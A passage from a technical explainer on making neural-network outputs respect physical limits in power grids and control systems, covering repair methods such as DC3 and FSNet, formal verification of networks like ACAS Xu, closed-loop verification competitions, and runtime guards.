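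Every answer meets demand and respects the generators' limits. The line limits are soft, as in US operators' dispatch programs, and each unit of overload adds a penalty of 150,000. This keeps the problem feasible whenever the generators can cover demand. An avoidable overload usually raises the cost enough to push the gap past the tolerance, and the solver then takes over. If the overload is unavoidable, as with the town's 140 MW, the solver's answer contains it too, and the certificate shows only that the answer's cost is close to the lowest available. A user who needs hard line limits still needs to check the overloads, which the method computes for every line.

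## Enforcing nonlinear physical laws

The layers described so far need a convex feasible set, and many physical laws do not give one. In a water main, for example, the pressure lost to friction grows roughly with the square of the flow. Suppose a pipe loses 10 m of head (pressure expressed as a height of water) at 100 litres per second and 40 m at 200. The average of these two states is 25 m at 150 litres per second, but the real loss at that flow is 22.5 m. The pipe's possible states lie on a curve that does not contain the straight line between them, so the feasible set is not convex.

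The AC equations multiply voltages by one another, so they also produce curved sets. Even a simple voltage limit can produce one. Many programs store a voltage's magnitude and angle as two coordinates, a and b, with magnitude √(a² + b²). If the magnitude must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 pu, the permitted points form a ring. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie in the ring, but their midpoint has a magnitude of 0.71 and lies in the hole. A raw answer at the centre has no single nearest permitted point, because every point on the inner edge is equally close.

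Averaging is also a problem in training. If the data contain two good answers to the same input, a network that minimises squared error learns something close to their average, which may be infeasible. Ajeyemi, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* that AC optimal power flow can have several optimal solutions for one set of demands, while a network returns only one answer per input.

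### How a correction gets stuck

Suppose a pumped-storage plant can either generate 100 to 200 MW or use 100 to 200 MW to pump water uphill, but cannot operate between those ranges. If the plant has to run and its line can import at most 90 MW, it cannot pump and must generate between 100 and 200 MW. A neural network, however, outputs a pumping level of 50 MW.

One way to repair this is to satisfy one rule at a time. The nearest output that the plant can produce is pumping at 100 MW. The line rule then reduces this to 90 MW, the plant rule raises it back to 100 MW, and the repair alternates between the two forever. For the town's two generators, the same kind of alternation got closer to a feasible answer in every round, because the rules there define convex sets and the plant rule does not. *A projection-based framework for gradient-free and parallel learning* (2025) notes that, under standard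 assumptions, repeated projection converges to a feasible point when the sets are convex and have a point in common.

Another way to repair an answer is to add up the squared violations and reduce the sum in small steps. This repair stops at 95 MW of pumping, where it breaks each rule by 5 MW. Any small change in either direction increases the sum, so the method can't find the feasible answers, which start 195 MW away. A program can try both modes for one plant, but 30 such plants have about a billion combinations.

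### DC3: complete, then correct

*DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) extends the approach of predicting some variables and computing the rest to nonlinear equalities. It solves the equalities numerically for the remaining variables, a step called completion.

For example, suppose two parallel water pipes together carry 300 litres per second. At 100 litres per second, the wide pipe loses 10 m of head and the narrow one loses 40 m. A network that predicts 180 in the wide pipe and 120 in the narrow one conserves water, so its prediction would satisfy a linear balance layer. But the pipes would lose 32.4 m and 57.6 m, and these losses must be equal because the pipes join the same two junctions. With completion, the network would predict only the total flow, and Newton's method would find the split by repeatedly replacing a curve with its tangent and solving the resulting linear equation.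 Starting from 180, its first step gives 199.1 for the wide pipe and its second gives 200.0. The narrow pipe carries the other 100, and both lose 40 m.

Researchers built conservation laws into neural networks before DC3, and in fields other than electricity. Donti and colleagues cite 2019 work by Beucler and others on conserving energy in neural networks that emulate part of a climate model. They describe such designs as special cases, and DC3 as a general method for handling equality and inequality constraints together. On a power grid, DC3's network predicts generator outputs and voltages, and a power-flow program solves for the remaining variables.

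Training has to account for how the computed variables respond to the predicted ones. If z is the predicted part, w the computed part and h(z, w) = 0 the equalities, then

∂w/∂z = −(∂h/∂w)⁻¹ ∂h/∂z.

The program then uses the same formula to correct the completed answer. It measures how far the answer exceeds its inequality limits, changes z in the direction that reduces the squared excess fastest, and adjusts w to match. If the two pipes could lose at most 30 m, correction would reduce the total flow from 300 towards 260 litres per second.

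The correction provably converges when the constraints are linear. For nonlinear constraints, Donti and colleagues argue that training leaves the answer close to the feasible set, where gradient steps usually work. This expectation is reasonable but unproven. Completion also depends on Newton's method finding a solution.

The grid test compared DC3 with PYPOWER, a conventional solver, on 100 test cases of a 57-bus AC problem. DC3's average cost was 3.82, versus 3.81 for PYPOWER, and its largest violation per case averaged 0.00 after rounding. Without completion, the largest equality violation averaged 0.14. Without correction, the largest inequality violation averaged only 0.01, so completion reduced violations more than correction did on this grid.

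Some constraint violations are reported as zero only because of rounding. In three of the 100 cases, DC3's solution cost 0.30%, 1.85% and 5.51% less than PYPOWER's, which Donti and colleagues attribute to slight violations. In the other 97 cases, it cost 0.22% more on average. DC3's speedup depends on the hardware. On a graphics card, DC3 took 0.089 seconds, about a tenth of PYPOWER's 0.949 seconds, even assuming a separate processor for every PYPOWER case. On an ordinary processor, it took 0.906 seconds, hardly faster than PYPOWER.

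### Searching along a line from a safe point

Gradient steps can stop at an infeasible point because they use only local information. Bisection avoids this by starting from a second answer that is already feasible. For the pumped-storage plant, suppose the feasible answer is to generate 150 MW and the network proposes pumping 50 MW, written as −50 MW. The midpoint is 50 MW, which the plant cannot produce, so the program tests 100 MW, halfway back to the feasible answer. That is feasible, so it next tests 75 MW, which is not. The remaining tests converge on 100 MW.

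*Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) writes the repaired answer as

f̃ = κ(f_NN − f_IP) + f_IP,

where f_NN is the network's answer, f_IP is the safe interior point and κ is between 0 and 1. The program keeps the largest κ that has passed its test. Since it returns either a tested point or the safe point itself, the result is feasible whatever the shape of the set.

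However, bisection may return a point far from the network's proposal. Without the import limit, pumping at 100 MW would be feasible and only 50 MW from the proposal. Bisection would still return 100 MW of generation, which is 150 MW away, because it searches only between the proposal and the safe point.

The harder problem is finding a safe point for every new input. *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch* addresses this problem for DistFlow, a system of nonconvex equations for local distribution grids that provides no formula for such a point. The paper constructs a smaller convex set inside the feasible set, where a simple formula gives a safe point. The guarantee covers every input for which this smaller set exists, but solutions outside the smaller set may cost less.

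*Efficient Bisection Projection to Ensure Neural-Network Solution Feasibility* instead trains a second network to predict the safe point. Training favours points well inside the limits, so that small prediction errors do not push them out. The theorems give sufficient conditions for the second network's points to be feasible and bound how much bisection can worsen the objective value. They cover feasible sets that are closed and bounded and have a non-empty interior, meaning that at least one feasible point has room to move in every direction. A curve such as the water pipe's has no interior, so any equalities have to be eliminated first, for example by completion.

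The method reportedly satisfies all constraints on problems such as grid management and inventory planning, with cost gaps similar to those of existing methods. It is also reportedly up to 10,000 times as fast as traditional projection, but this compares two ways of repairing an answer and doesn't measure a speedup over a conventional solver for the whole problem. Full constraint satisfaction is guaranteed only if the second network predicts a feasible point. Otherwise, bisection may have no feasible point to return.

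### FSNet and the condition behind its guarantee

Nguyen and Donti (2025), in *FSNet*, treat equalities and inequalities together. Their repair step starts from the network's answer and reduces

φ(s) = ‖h(s)‖² + ‖max(g(s), 0)‖²,

the sum of squared violations, where h(s) = 0 are the equalities and g(s) ≤ 0 the inequalities. It stops when φ or its slope falls below a small threshold. Training minimises the cost of the repaired answer plus a penalty on how far the repair had to move it.

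This is the kind of descent that stopped at 95 MW of pumping, and the theorem excludes such cases by assumption. It requires φ to have a minimum value φ*, its gradient to change at a rate of at most L, and some positive constant μ to satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

‖∇φ(s)‖² ≥ 2μ(φ(s) − φ*)

at every s. In other words, the slope can be zero only where φ is at its lowest. At 95 MW of pumping the slope is zero, but φ is 5² + 5² = 50 and φ* is 0, so no positive μ works.

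When the conditions hold, each gradient step multiplies the excess of φ over φ* by at most 1 − μ/L. If μ/L is 0.1, about 130 steps cut the excess to a millionth of its initial value. If a feasible answer exists, φ* is 0 and the repair converges to a feasible answer. A second theorem shows that training converges to a stationary point under further assumptions about boundedness and smoothness. The result on cost is much weaker because it assumes that the network's answer is already a global minimiser of the training objective and that the penalty weight grows without limit. Nguyen and Donti call this assumption stringent.

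The FSNet experiments used artificial problems with 100 variables and 2,000 test cases for each problem type. The conventional solver for the nonconvex problems was IPOPT, a widely used program that searches for local optima.

| Nonconvex problem | Mean equality violation | Mean cost gap | Worst cost gap | Speedup in batches | Speedup one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic program | 0.00009 | 0.15% | 8.9% | 87 | 2.7 |
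| With quadratic constraints | 0.00010 | −0.67% | 8.8% | 981 | 37 |
| With cone constraints | 0.00006 | −2,300% | 67% | 2,995 | 117 |

Each violation figure is a sum over all the equalities in a case, so the violation of any single equality is very small. A negative gap means that FSNet found a lower objective value than IPOPT, which is possible because IPOPT may settle in a poor local optimum. The −2,300% figure is a poor measure of the improvement, since a relative gap becomes enormous when the solver's own objective is close to zero. The last column is the relevant one for an operator who needs one dispatch every five minutes. The batch speedups matter more for risk simulations with thousands of cases, and they compare a graphics card with an ordinary processor.

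Including the repair in training was essential. When Nguyen and Donti trained networks on convex problems without passing gradients through the repair steps, the answers were still feasible, but their average cost gaps were 14%, 37% and 181% on three problem types. Passing gradients through the first ten steps reduced the gaps to 0.015%, 0.032% and 0.136%.

Nguyen and Donti note that FSNet can perform well on problems that violate the theorem's assumptions. The near-zero violations in such cases are measured results, not guarantees, so a repair could still get stuck on the next input. *A faster problem-solving tool that guarantees feasibility* (2025), an MIT news article about FSNet, states the guarantee without these assumptions. It also quotes Kyri Baker of the University of Colorado Boulder, who did not work on FSNet, as saying that for physical systems "close to optimal means nothing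 without feasibility." Users can at least detect a failed repair by checking whether φ is still above the threshold afterward.

### Learning the next step instead of the answer

Ajeyemi and colleagues avoid predicting an optimal solution at all. Their network starts from the grid's current settings and predicts a small change that lowers the cost without pushing any quantity past its limit. They designed the method, a learned version of an algorithm called the safe gradient flow, for distribution grids with controllable equipment such as solar inverters. It repeats three steps:

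1. It obtains the present voltages and currents, either from meters or from a power-flow program.
2. It finds the change in settings closest to the direction of steepest cost reduction, subject to a limit on how fast each quantity may approach its bound.
3. It applies the change and returns to the first step.

For an upper voltage limit of 1.05 pu, the rule in the second step lets the voltage v rise at a rate of at most β(1.05 − v), where β is a constant that the designer chooses. If β is 1, a voltage of 1.04 pu may rise by at most 0.01 pu per unit of time, and a voltage of 1.06 pu must fall at least that fast. A rising voltage therefore slows down as it nears the limit and does not cross it.

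The second step is a convex quadratic program with exactly one solution, which varies continuously with the inputs. This makes it a much better target for a network than the set of AC optima. The network replaces only this program, and the nonlinear physics still comes from the meters or the power-flow program.

Because the network makes errors, the guarantee allows small violations, and Ajeyemi and colleagues call the resulting settings "practically feasible". If the voltages start within a slightly widened band, they stay within it. The upper limit of the band is

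1.05 + ε + 2E + ‖Γ‖e/β,

where ε is the measurement error, E the error of the linear voltage model used to form the quadratic program, Γ that model's table of sensitivities, and e the network's largest error. The size of Γ was below 0.0982 in their experiments. If ε were 0.001, E 0.002, e 0.01 and β 1, the upper limit would be about 1.056. The designer could then train the network with a limit of 1.044 to keep the real voltage below 1.05.

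The proof assumes that the power-flow equations have a unique, smoothly varying solution near normal voltages, that the quadratic program remains solvable despite the errors, and that the settings start close enough to a well-behaved local optimum. The theorem also assumes that the settings change continuously, while the test updated them every ten seconds. In the theorem, e is the largest error anywhere in the region that the training data covers, whereas the test measured a root-mean-square error of 0.0013. A small average error does not bound the largest error, so tightening the limits by an estimate of e gives less assurance than tightening them by a proven value.

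The test used a 93-node medium-voltage grid with realistic solar and demand data from 6:00 to 20:00. The learned method kept voltages near or below 1.05 pu, with brief, slight overshoots. A network trained directly to imitate IPOPT's solutions had longer overvoltages, although it learned from 80,000 examples, compared with 60,000 for the learned method.

One step of the learned method took 0.0026 seconds, compared with 0.1158 seconds for solving the quadratic program and 0.771 seconds for IPOPT. The 297-fold speedup over IPOPT compares a single step with a complete solution. When Ajeyemi and colleagues repeated the steps offline until they converged, the method took 0.047 seconds, about a sixteenth of IPOPT's time. They compared voltages and running times but did not report the difference in cost. The cost includes discarded solar power, so the test does not show how much solar output the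 method gave up to hold the voltages down.

### Restoring an AC answer from a DC one

Grid operators already compute DC dispatches quickly. Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026), in *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*, use such a dispatch as the starting point for an AC one. Their network takes the demand at every bus and the DC dispatch, and predicts a correction to each generator's active output, along with the generator voltages that the DC form leaves out. Learning a correction is easier than learning the whole solution because an untrained network that outputs values near zero starts close to the DC dispatch.

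During training, Ipopt searches near the network's answer for an AC-feasible answer with a low cost. The network is trained to minimize the distance between the two. As with OptNet, the derivatives come from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. The program also stores the repaired answers and uses them as training targets for ten more passes, which are faster because they need no solver. Because Ipopt produces the AC answers during training, the method needs no solved AC cases in advance, though it does need DC solutions.

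In use, there are two ways to finish the calculation. The strict version runs Ipopt again to repair the network's answer. The fast version runs a power-flow program, which satisfies the AC equations but does not enforce equipment limits. Chen and colleagues tested both on a European grid model with 9,241 buses and 1,445 generators, with demand between 80% and 120% of its nominal value. They trained on 350 cases and tested on 100. The table gives the largest violation in each case, averaged over the cases.

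| Method | Time per case | Speedup | Largest violation | Cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipopt alone | 8 s | 1 | none beyond tolerance | 0 |
| Strict version | 5 s | 1.6 | none beyond tolerance | 0.07% |
| Fast version | 0.2 s | 40 | 0.66 | 0.60% |
| DC3, started from AC voltages | 0.2 s | 40 | 4.43 | 0.54% |

Chen and colleagues report an average violation on the order of 10⁻⁴ for the fast version. That average covers all the limited quantities, most of which have no violation, but the largest violation per case averages 0.66 and comes from the generators' reactive-power limits. On the study's base of 100 MVA, that is 66 megavars (the unit of reactive power), which a generator may be unable to supply. The voltage would then differ from the prediction. Chen and colleagues recommend the fast version only where an operator can tolerate some violation of these limits, and write that strict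 feasibility requires the optimisation step.

In the strict version, no theorem guarantees that Ipopt will find a feasible answer. It is a local solver working on a nonconvex problem, so it can fail. However, it checks the constraints before reporting success, so the user can see when it has failed. Getting this assurance means replacing the power-flow program with Ipopt, which raises the time from 0.2 to 5 seconds.

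DC3 had more trouble with the large grid, where training failed because the power-flow program could not find solutions for the untrained network's predictions. Starting from DC solutions did not help, and training succeeded only when Chen and colleagues supplied voltages from solved AC cases. DC3 worked well on a 118-bus grid, with a largest violation of 0.0008 and a cost gap of 0.11%. Nguyen and Donti also found that Newton's method sometimes diverged during completion on their artificial nonconvex problems. A good result on a small grid is therefore weak evidence that completion will work on a large one.

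Chen and colleagues also removed single lines from the 9,241-bus grid without retraining the neural network. The DC dispatch already reflects the missing line, so the neural network needs to learn only how the DC and AC solutions differ. For the fast version, the average largest violation of the reactive-power limits was 0.64 after random outages and 0.68 after outages of the most heavily loaded lines, close to the 0.66 without an outage. But these figures exclude 11% of the random outages and 13% of the others, because the DC problem had no optimal solution or the AC power-flow equations were numerically ill-conditioned. The excluded cases may include the outages that operators most need to analyse.

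## Proving that a trained model respects its limits

The repair methods above correct each answer while the model is in use, and for nonlinear limits they either take extra time or lack a firm guarantee. Formal verification instead proves mathematically, before the trained network is used, that a property holds for every input in a stated set. Engineers can design and train the network however they like, as long as a verifier can handle its operations, and the network then runs at full speed. However, the proof depends on the exact weights, so engineers have to repeat it whenever they retrain.

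A proof covers every input in a continuous range, including those that no test would sample. On a grid with 100 uncertain demands, testing every combination of a high and a low value for each demand would take about 10³⁰ tests and would still miss the values in between. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), which applies verification to power systems, starts from the observation that accuracy on a test set provides no provable guarantee.

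### A proof for a network with one input

Suppose a network sets the output of the town's remote plant. Its input x is the demand minus 100 MW, and x lies between −20 and 20. After training, the network computes

60 + 0.4 max(0, x) + 0.3 max(0, −x).

The property to prove is that the output never exceeds the line's 70 MW limit. This network raises the remote plant's output whether demand falls below 100 MW or rises above it, which is an odd way to run the plant but doesn't break any rules.

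Bound propagation passes ranges, instead of single numbers, through the network's layers. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, treats the ranges as independent of each other. Each of the two ReLU terms lies between 0 and 20, so the output is at most 60 + 8 + 6 = 74 MW. This is above the 70 MW limit, so the bound doesn't prove that the model respects it. The bound is loose because the first term reaches 20 only at x = 20 and the second only at x = −20, but interval arithmetic allows both at once.

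Splitting the range at x = 0 removes the problem. For x between 0 and 20, the second term is zero and the output is at most 68 MW. For x between −20 and 0, the first term is zero and the output is at most 66 MW. Every permitted x lies in one of the two halves, so the limit holds.

Linear bounds prove the limit without a split. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Over this range, 10 + 0.5x is never below max(0, x), and 10 − 0.5x is never below max(0, −x). Substituting the lines for the ReLUs gives

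60 + 0.4(10 + 0.5x) + 0.3(10 − 0.5x) = 67 + 0.05x,

which is at most 68 MW. The lines still contain x, so most of the rise in one term cancels the fall in the other. In a deeper network, the method works backwards through the layers in the same way until it has bounded the output by a linear function of the inputs.

When a ReLU has a negative weight, an upper bound on the output requires a line below the ReLU. The faulty network with its kink at 78 sets the remote plant to d − max(0, d − 78), where d is a demand between 0 and 130 MW. Any line α(d − 78) with α between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU. The bound on the output is 130 MW when α = 0 and 78 MW when α = 1. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes to tighten the bound. Here it would prove that the network never overloads the 70 MW power line by more than 8 MW.

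### Encoding the network exactly

Linear bounds can still be too loose, especially in deep networks. A mixed-integer program avoids this by describing the network exactly, with linear inequalities and one variable per ReLU that must be 0 or 1. For a ReLU with input z between L and U, output y and on-off variable b, the inequalities are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Ub, y ≤ z − L(1 − b).

The constraints force the ReLU's output y to equal its input z when b is 1 and to be 0 when b is 0. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) presents this kind of encoding as the successor to earlier ones that produced too many branches because they listed the two cases of every ReLU separately.

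A solver can now search for the input that gives the largest output. For the one-input network, it finds a maximum of 68 MW at x = 20, so the output stays within the limit by 2 MW. If the limit were 66 MW, the worst-case violation, which is the largest amount by which the network's output can break the limit over the stated inputs, would be 2 MW.

The solver's speed depends heavily on L and U. The range between them must contain every value that z can take, but should be no wider than necessary. Solvers usually begin with an easier linear problem in which b can take any value between 0 and 1. With L and U at −20 and 20, the easier problem gives a maximum of 68 MW for the one-input network, which settles the question without splitting. With −1,000 and 1,000, the encoding is still correct, but the easier problem gives 411 MW and the solver has to start splitting. *Identifying Critical Neurons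 in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming* (2020) notes this dependence on tight bounds. Loose bounds in early layers also loosen those in later ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) therefore computes rough bounds by interval arithmetic first, and solves slower linear programs only where a tighter bound could help.

### Branch-and-bound and its three verdicts

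Branch-and-bound combines cheap bounds with splitting. For an upper limit on the output, a typical verifier works as follows:

1. It computes an upper bound on the output over the whole input set. If the bound is within the limit, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise it tries some actual inputs. If one of them breaks the limit, the verifier stops and reports it.
3. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either by dividing the input range or by treating the on and off states of one ReLU separately. It then repeats the procedure on each part and drops every part that it has proved.

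"Verified" means that the verifier proved the property for every input in the set. "Falsified" means that it found a specific input that breaks the property, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. "Unknown" means that it ran out of time or precision before doing either. Interval arithmetic without splitting returns "unknown" for the one-input network, although the limit holds.

A sound verifier never certifies a false property, and a complete one can prove or disprove any property given enough time. Interval arithmetic alone is sound but not complete. Mixed-integer solvers are in principle both sound and complete, but rounding errors can make them unsound in practice.

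Verification can take an enormous amount of time, because n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete. The proof uses a ReLU as a logical "or". If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Networks can therefore encode 3-SAT, a family of logic puzzles that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in every case.

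Practical cases can be much easier because many ReLUs never change state over the input range. For demands from 0 to 70 MW, the faulty network's one ReLU is always off, so the network's output equals the demand and a verifier can prove the 70 MW limit without splitting.

### ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system uses the positions and speeds of its own aircraft and an intruder to choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design stored its decisions in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Developers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 MB in total.

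The system uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network takes five inputs (the distance, two angles and two speeds), has 300 ReLUs in six layers, and outputs a score for each advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Engineers had previously tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out a wrong advisory between the simulated cases.

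Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method for linear programs. It lets a ReLU's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function, repairs these violations one by one, and splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after five failed repairs. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often determined the state of all the others.

They used it to check ten properties, each over a stated range of inputs.

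| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear" score stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all |
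| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved |

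Reluplex proved the property in 130 of the 171 combinations of property and network, refuted it in 36 and timed out on five. The 41 proofs of the first property took about 110 hours in total.

The two refutations had different causes. The counterexample to property 8 was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table, which simulations had also shown, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining. The 35 failures of property 2 reflected a fault in the written property, because the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so "clear" may score poorly for an aircraft that is already turning, even when the intruder is far away.

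Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simpler questions about two of the networks. Reluplex answered each within 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial solver given a mixed-integer encoding, answered three within a second but could not answer the other five within four hours. However, the encoding used a very large constant in place of tight values of L and U, which probably put Gurobi at a disadvantage.

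### Searching for the largest loss of supply

The ACAS Xu properties are about a network's own output, but a grid operator often cares about a consequence that also depends on other programs. In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) studied networks that decide which power lines to switch off when there is a risk of wildfire. An energised line can start a fire, but switching it off may leave customers without power, which engineers call load shedding. An exact solver needs more than 15 hours to choose the lines on a 118-bus grid, so the team trained networks to predict the solver's choices.

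After the network has chosen the lines, the operator can still adjust the generators to shed as little load as possible. But if the network switches off the town's line when demand is 110 MW, 50 MW goes unserved whatever the operator does. Verification therefore treats the problem as a contest between an imagined attacker, who chooses the inputs that make the network's decisions most harmful, and a defender, who adjusts the generators to limit the damage.

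Chevalier and colleagues let every demand vary by 25% in either direction, and let the fire risks and the weight on fire risk vary between 0.25 and 0.75. They replaced the AC equations in the defender's problem with a convex approximation that never overstates the load shed. They then used duality, as in the price bound on the town's dispatch cost, to turn the defender's minimisation into a maximisation. This merged the two nested problems into one, which a local solver can search.

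The search covered four networks on each of three grids and took about 1 to 31 seconds. The largest network had 9.6 million parameters. Chevalier and colleagues compared the search with 100 random inputs for each network. After they rounded the line decisions to on or off and applied the full AC equations, the search had found more load shedding than the worst random input in all 12 cases. Load shedding was 2.6 to 3.6 times the worst random result on the 24-bus grid and 22% to 44% above it on the 118-bus grid.

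On the 14-bus grid, the worst inputs had most active-power demands at their upper limits but most reactive-power demands at their lower limits. Chevalier and colleagues had expected high reactive demand to cause more shedding. They suggest that low reactive demand leads the network to switch off more lines.

The random tests are a weak benchmark because 100 samples cover very little of the input range. On the 118-bus grid, Chevalier and colleagues also discarded samples for which the program could not find a new operating point, which sometimes happened because the largest neural networks switched off many lines. The figures also don't show how much of the load shedding is due to the neural network, since an exact solver would also switch off lines and might shed load under the same conditions.

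The result is also only a lower bound on the worst case. Because the search may have missed a worse input, it can refute a claim that shedding never exceeds some amount but cannot prove it. A proof needs an upper bound, which Chevalier and colleagues leave to future work.

### A safe network can steer an unsafe plant

When a network controls equipment, each output changes the plant's state, and the new state becomes the network's next input. A proof about single outputs does not cover this loop. Suppose a network provably never lets more than 50 litres per second into a tank, and consumers draw 40. If the network keeps the inflow at 50, the tank gains 36,000 litres an hour and eventually overflows, even though every command was within the limit.

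Property 3 of ACAS Xu has the same weakness. Its proof covers cases where the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and the two aircraft are flying towards each other, each at more than 950 feet per second. At those speeds they meet in under a second, and a strong turn changes the heading by only three degrees per second. The network's advisory is correct, but it comes too late to prevent a collision if the aircraft are at the same altitude.

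Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, constant speeds, an intruder that flies straight, and an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and at once. Their method rounds the positions, speeds and headings before they reach the network, so the network has only finitely many possible inputs. It then works backwards from the near-collisions, second by second, to check whether any of them could begin with the aircraft outside the system's range of 60,760 feet.

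Bak and Tran divided the near-collisions into about 1.27 million groups and usually found an unsafe encounter within a minute. These encounters also led to near-collisions when replayed on the original networks, without rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into it.

They proved that the rounded system is safe if its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes. At speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found another near-collision when using the original networks. The proof applies only to the version that rounds its inputs, so an operator relying on it would have to fly that version.

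They also measured how often random simulation would have found the problem, using batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. For aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. For aircraft whose altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07, or about one near-collision in 21 million encounters, so a single batch would most likely have missed the danger.

### The 2026 ARCH competition

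Most verifiers of control loops work forwards in time. They start with a set of possible states, bound the commands the network could give over that set, and then bound the states the plant could reach by the next control step. They repeat the calculation from this new set. To be sound, each new set has to contain every state the plant could reach, so it is usually somewhat too large, and the excess carries over to the next step. If each step widened the set by an extra 1%, the set would be about 1.6 times its true width after 50 steps and about 145 times after 500.

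The ARCH workshop holds a yearly competition for these tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, including a car's cruise control, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. Only CORA reported results for every version of every benchmark. Another competition, VNN-COMP, covers networks on their own.

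| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

A falsified result is a success for the tool, since it shows that the controller fails. One of immrax's two falsified results is doubtful. For the attitude control of a rotating body, the results table lists immrax's result as falsified, but the text describes it as verified, and the other three tools verified the controller.

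No tool solved the full docking benchmark. The spacecraft's permitted speed depends on its distance from the target, which makes the limit nonlinear. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinearity. Simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but CORA's reachable sets grew too large to prove it. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of starting velocities was halved.

In the CartPole benchmark, a network balances a pole on a moving cart and acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA verified the network only for starting ranges cut to 40% of their width in each of four dimensions, which is about 2.6% of the original set. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" for the balancing task.

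The tools also perform very differently on the same problem. CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and had to split the starting set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach verified it only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide.

The result also depends on how the tool models the control loop. Three tools verified a single-pendulum controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, falsified the controller because the tool assumes that the network acts continuously. In a benchmark based on vertical collision avoidance, the pilot can respond to an advisory with several different accelerations. For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the system for a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration, but falsified it for one who always chooses the worst. The system therefore fails the specification,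 which requires safety for every choice.

Training can make a controller easier to verify. The navigation benchmark has two controllers for the same robot, one with ordinary training and one trained on whole sets of nearby states instead of single points. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds, and JuliaReach could verify only the second.

The 2026 competition reused the benchmarks from 2025, and the verdicts hardly changed, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some problems. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifiers can analyse some larger networks on their own, but repeated interaction with the plant makes even these small controllers hard to verify.

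## Placing a guard around an unverified model

A runtime guard is a small program that checks each of the model's outputs during operation and corrects or replaces any unsafe command before it reaches the equipment. Engineers verify only the guard, so the model can be any size and they can retrain it without a new proof.

The guard must keep the system inside a safety envelope, the region of states where some available action can always keep it safe. A projection layer also corrects each output, but it handles each one separately. A guard for equipment that changes over time must also account for what each action will make unavoidable later.

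### Why checking the next state is not enough

Suppose the water level in a tank is 4.3 m and the limit is 5.0 m. Consumers lower the level by 0.1 m per time step. The inflow currently adds 0.6 m per step, and because the valve closes slowly, that amount can fall by at most 0.2 m from one step to the next. An unverified model controls the valve and proposes to keep the inflow at 0.6 m per step.

A guard that simulates one step ahead calculates a level of 4.8 m and approves the proposal. But in the following step the valve can only reduce the inflow to 0.4, so the level rises to at least 5.1 m. If the inflow is 0.5 instead, the valve can still close in time. The table shows both cases, with the valve closing as fast as it can after the first step.

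| Inflow in the first step | Level after one step | After two steps | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.8 m | 5.1 m | 5.2 m |
| 0.5 | 4.7 m | 4.9 m | 4.9 m |

The overflow became unavoidable when the guard approved 0.6, although the level was still 0.2 m below the limit one step later. The guard therefore has to check whether the tank can still be kept safe after the proposed action, and not only whether the next state is safe. If L is the level after a step and q is the inflow during that step, the tank can stay within its limit exactly when

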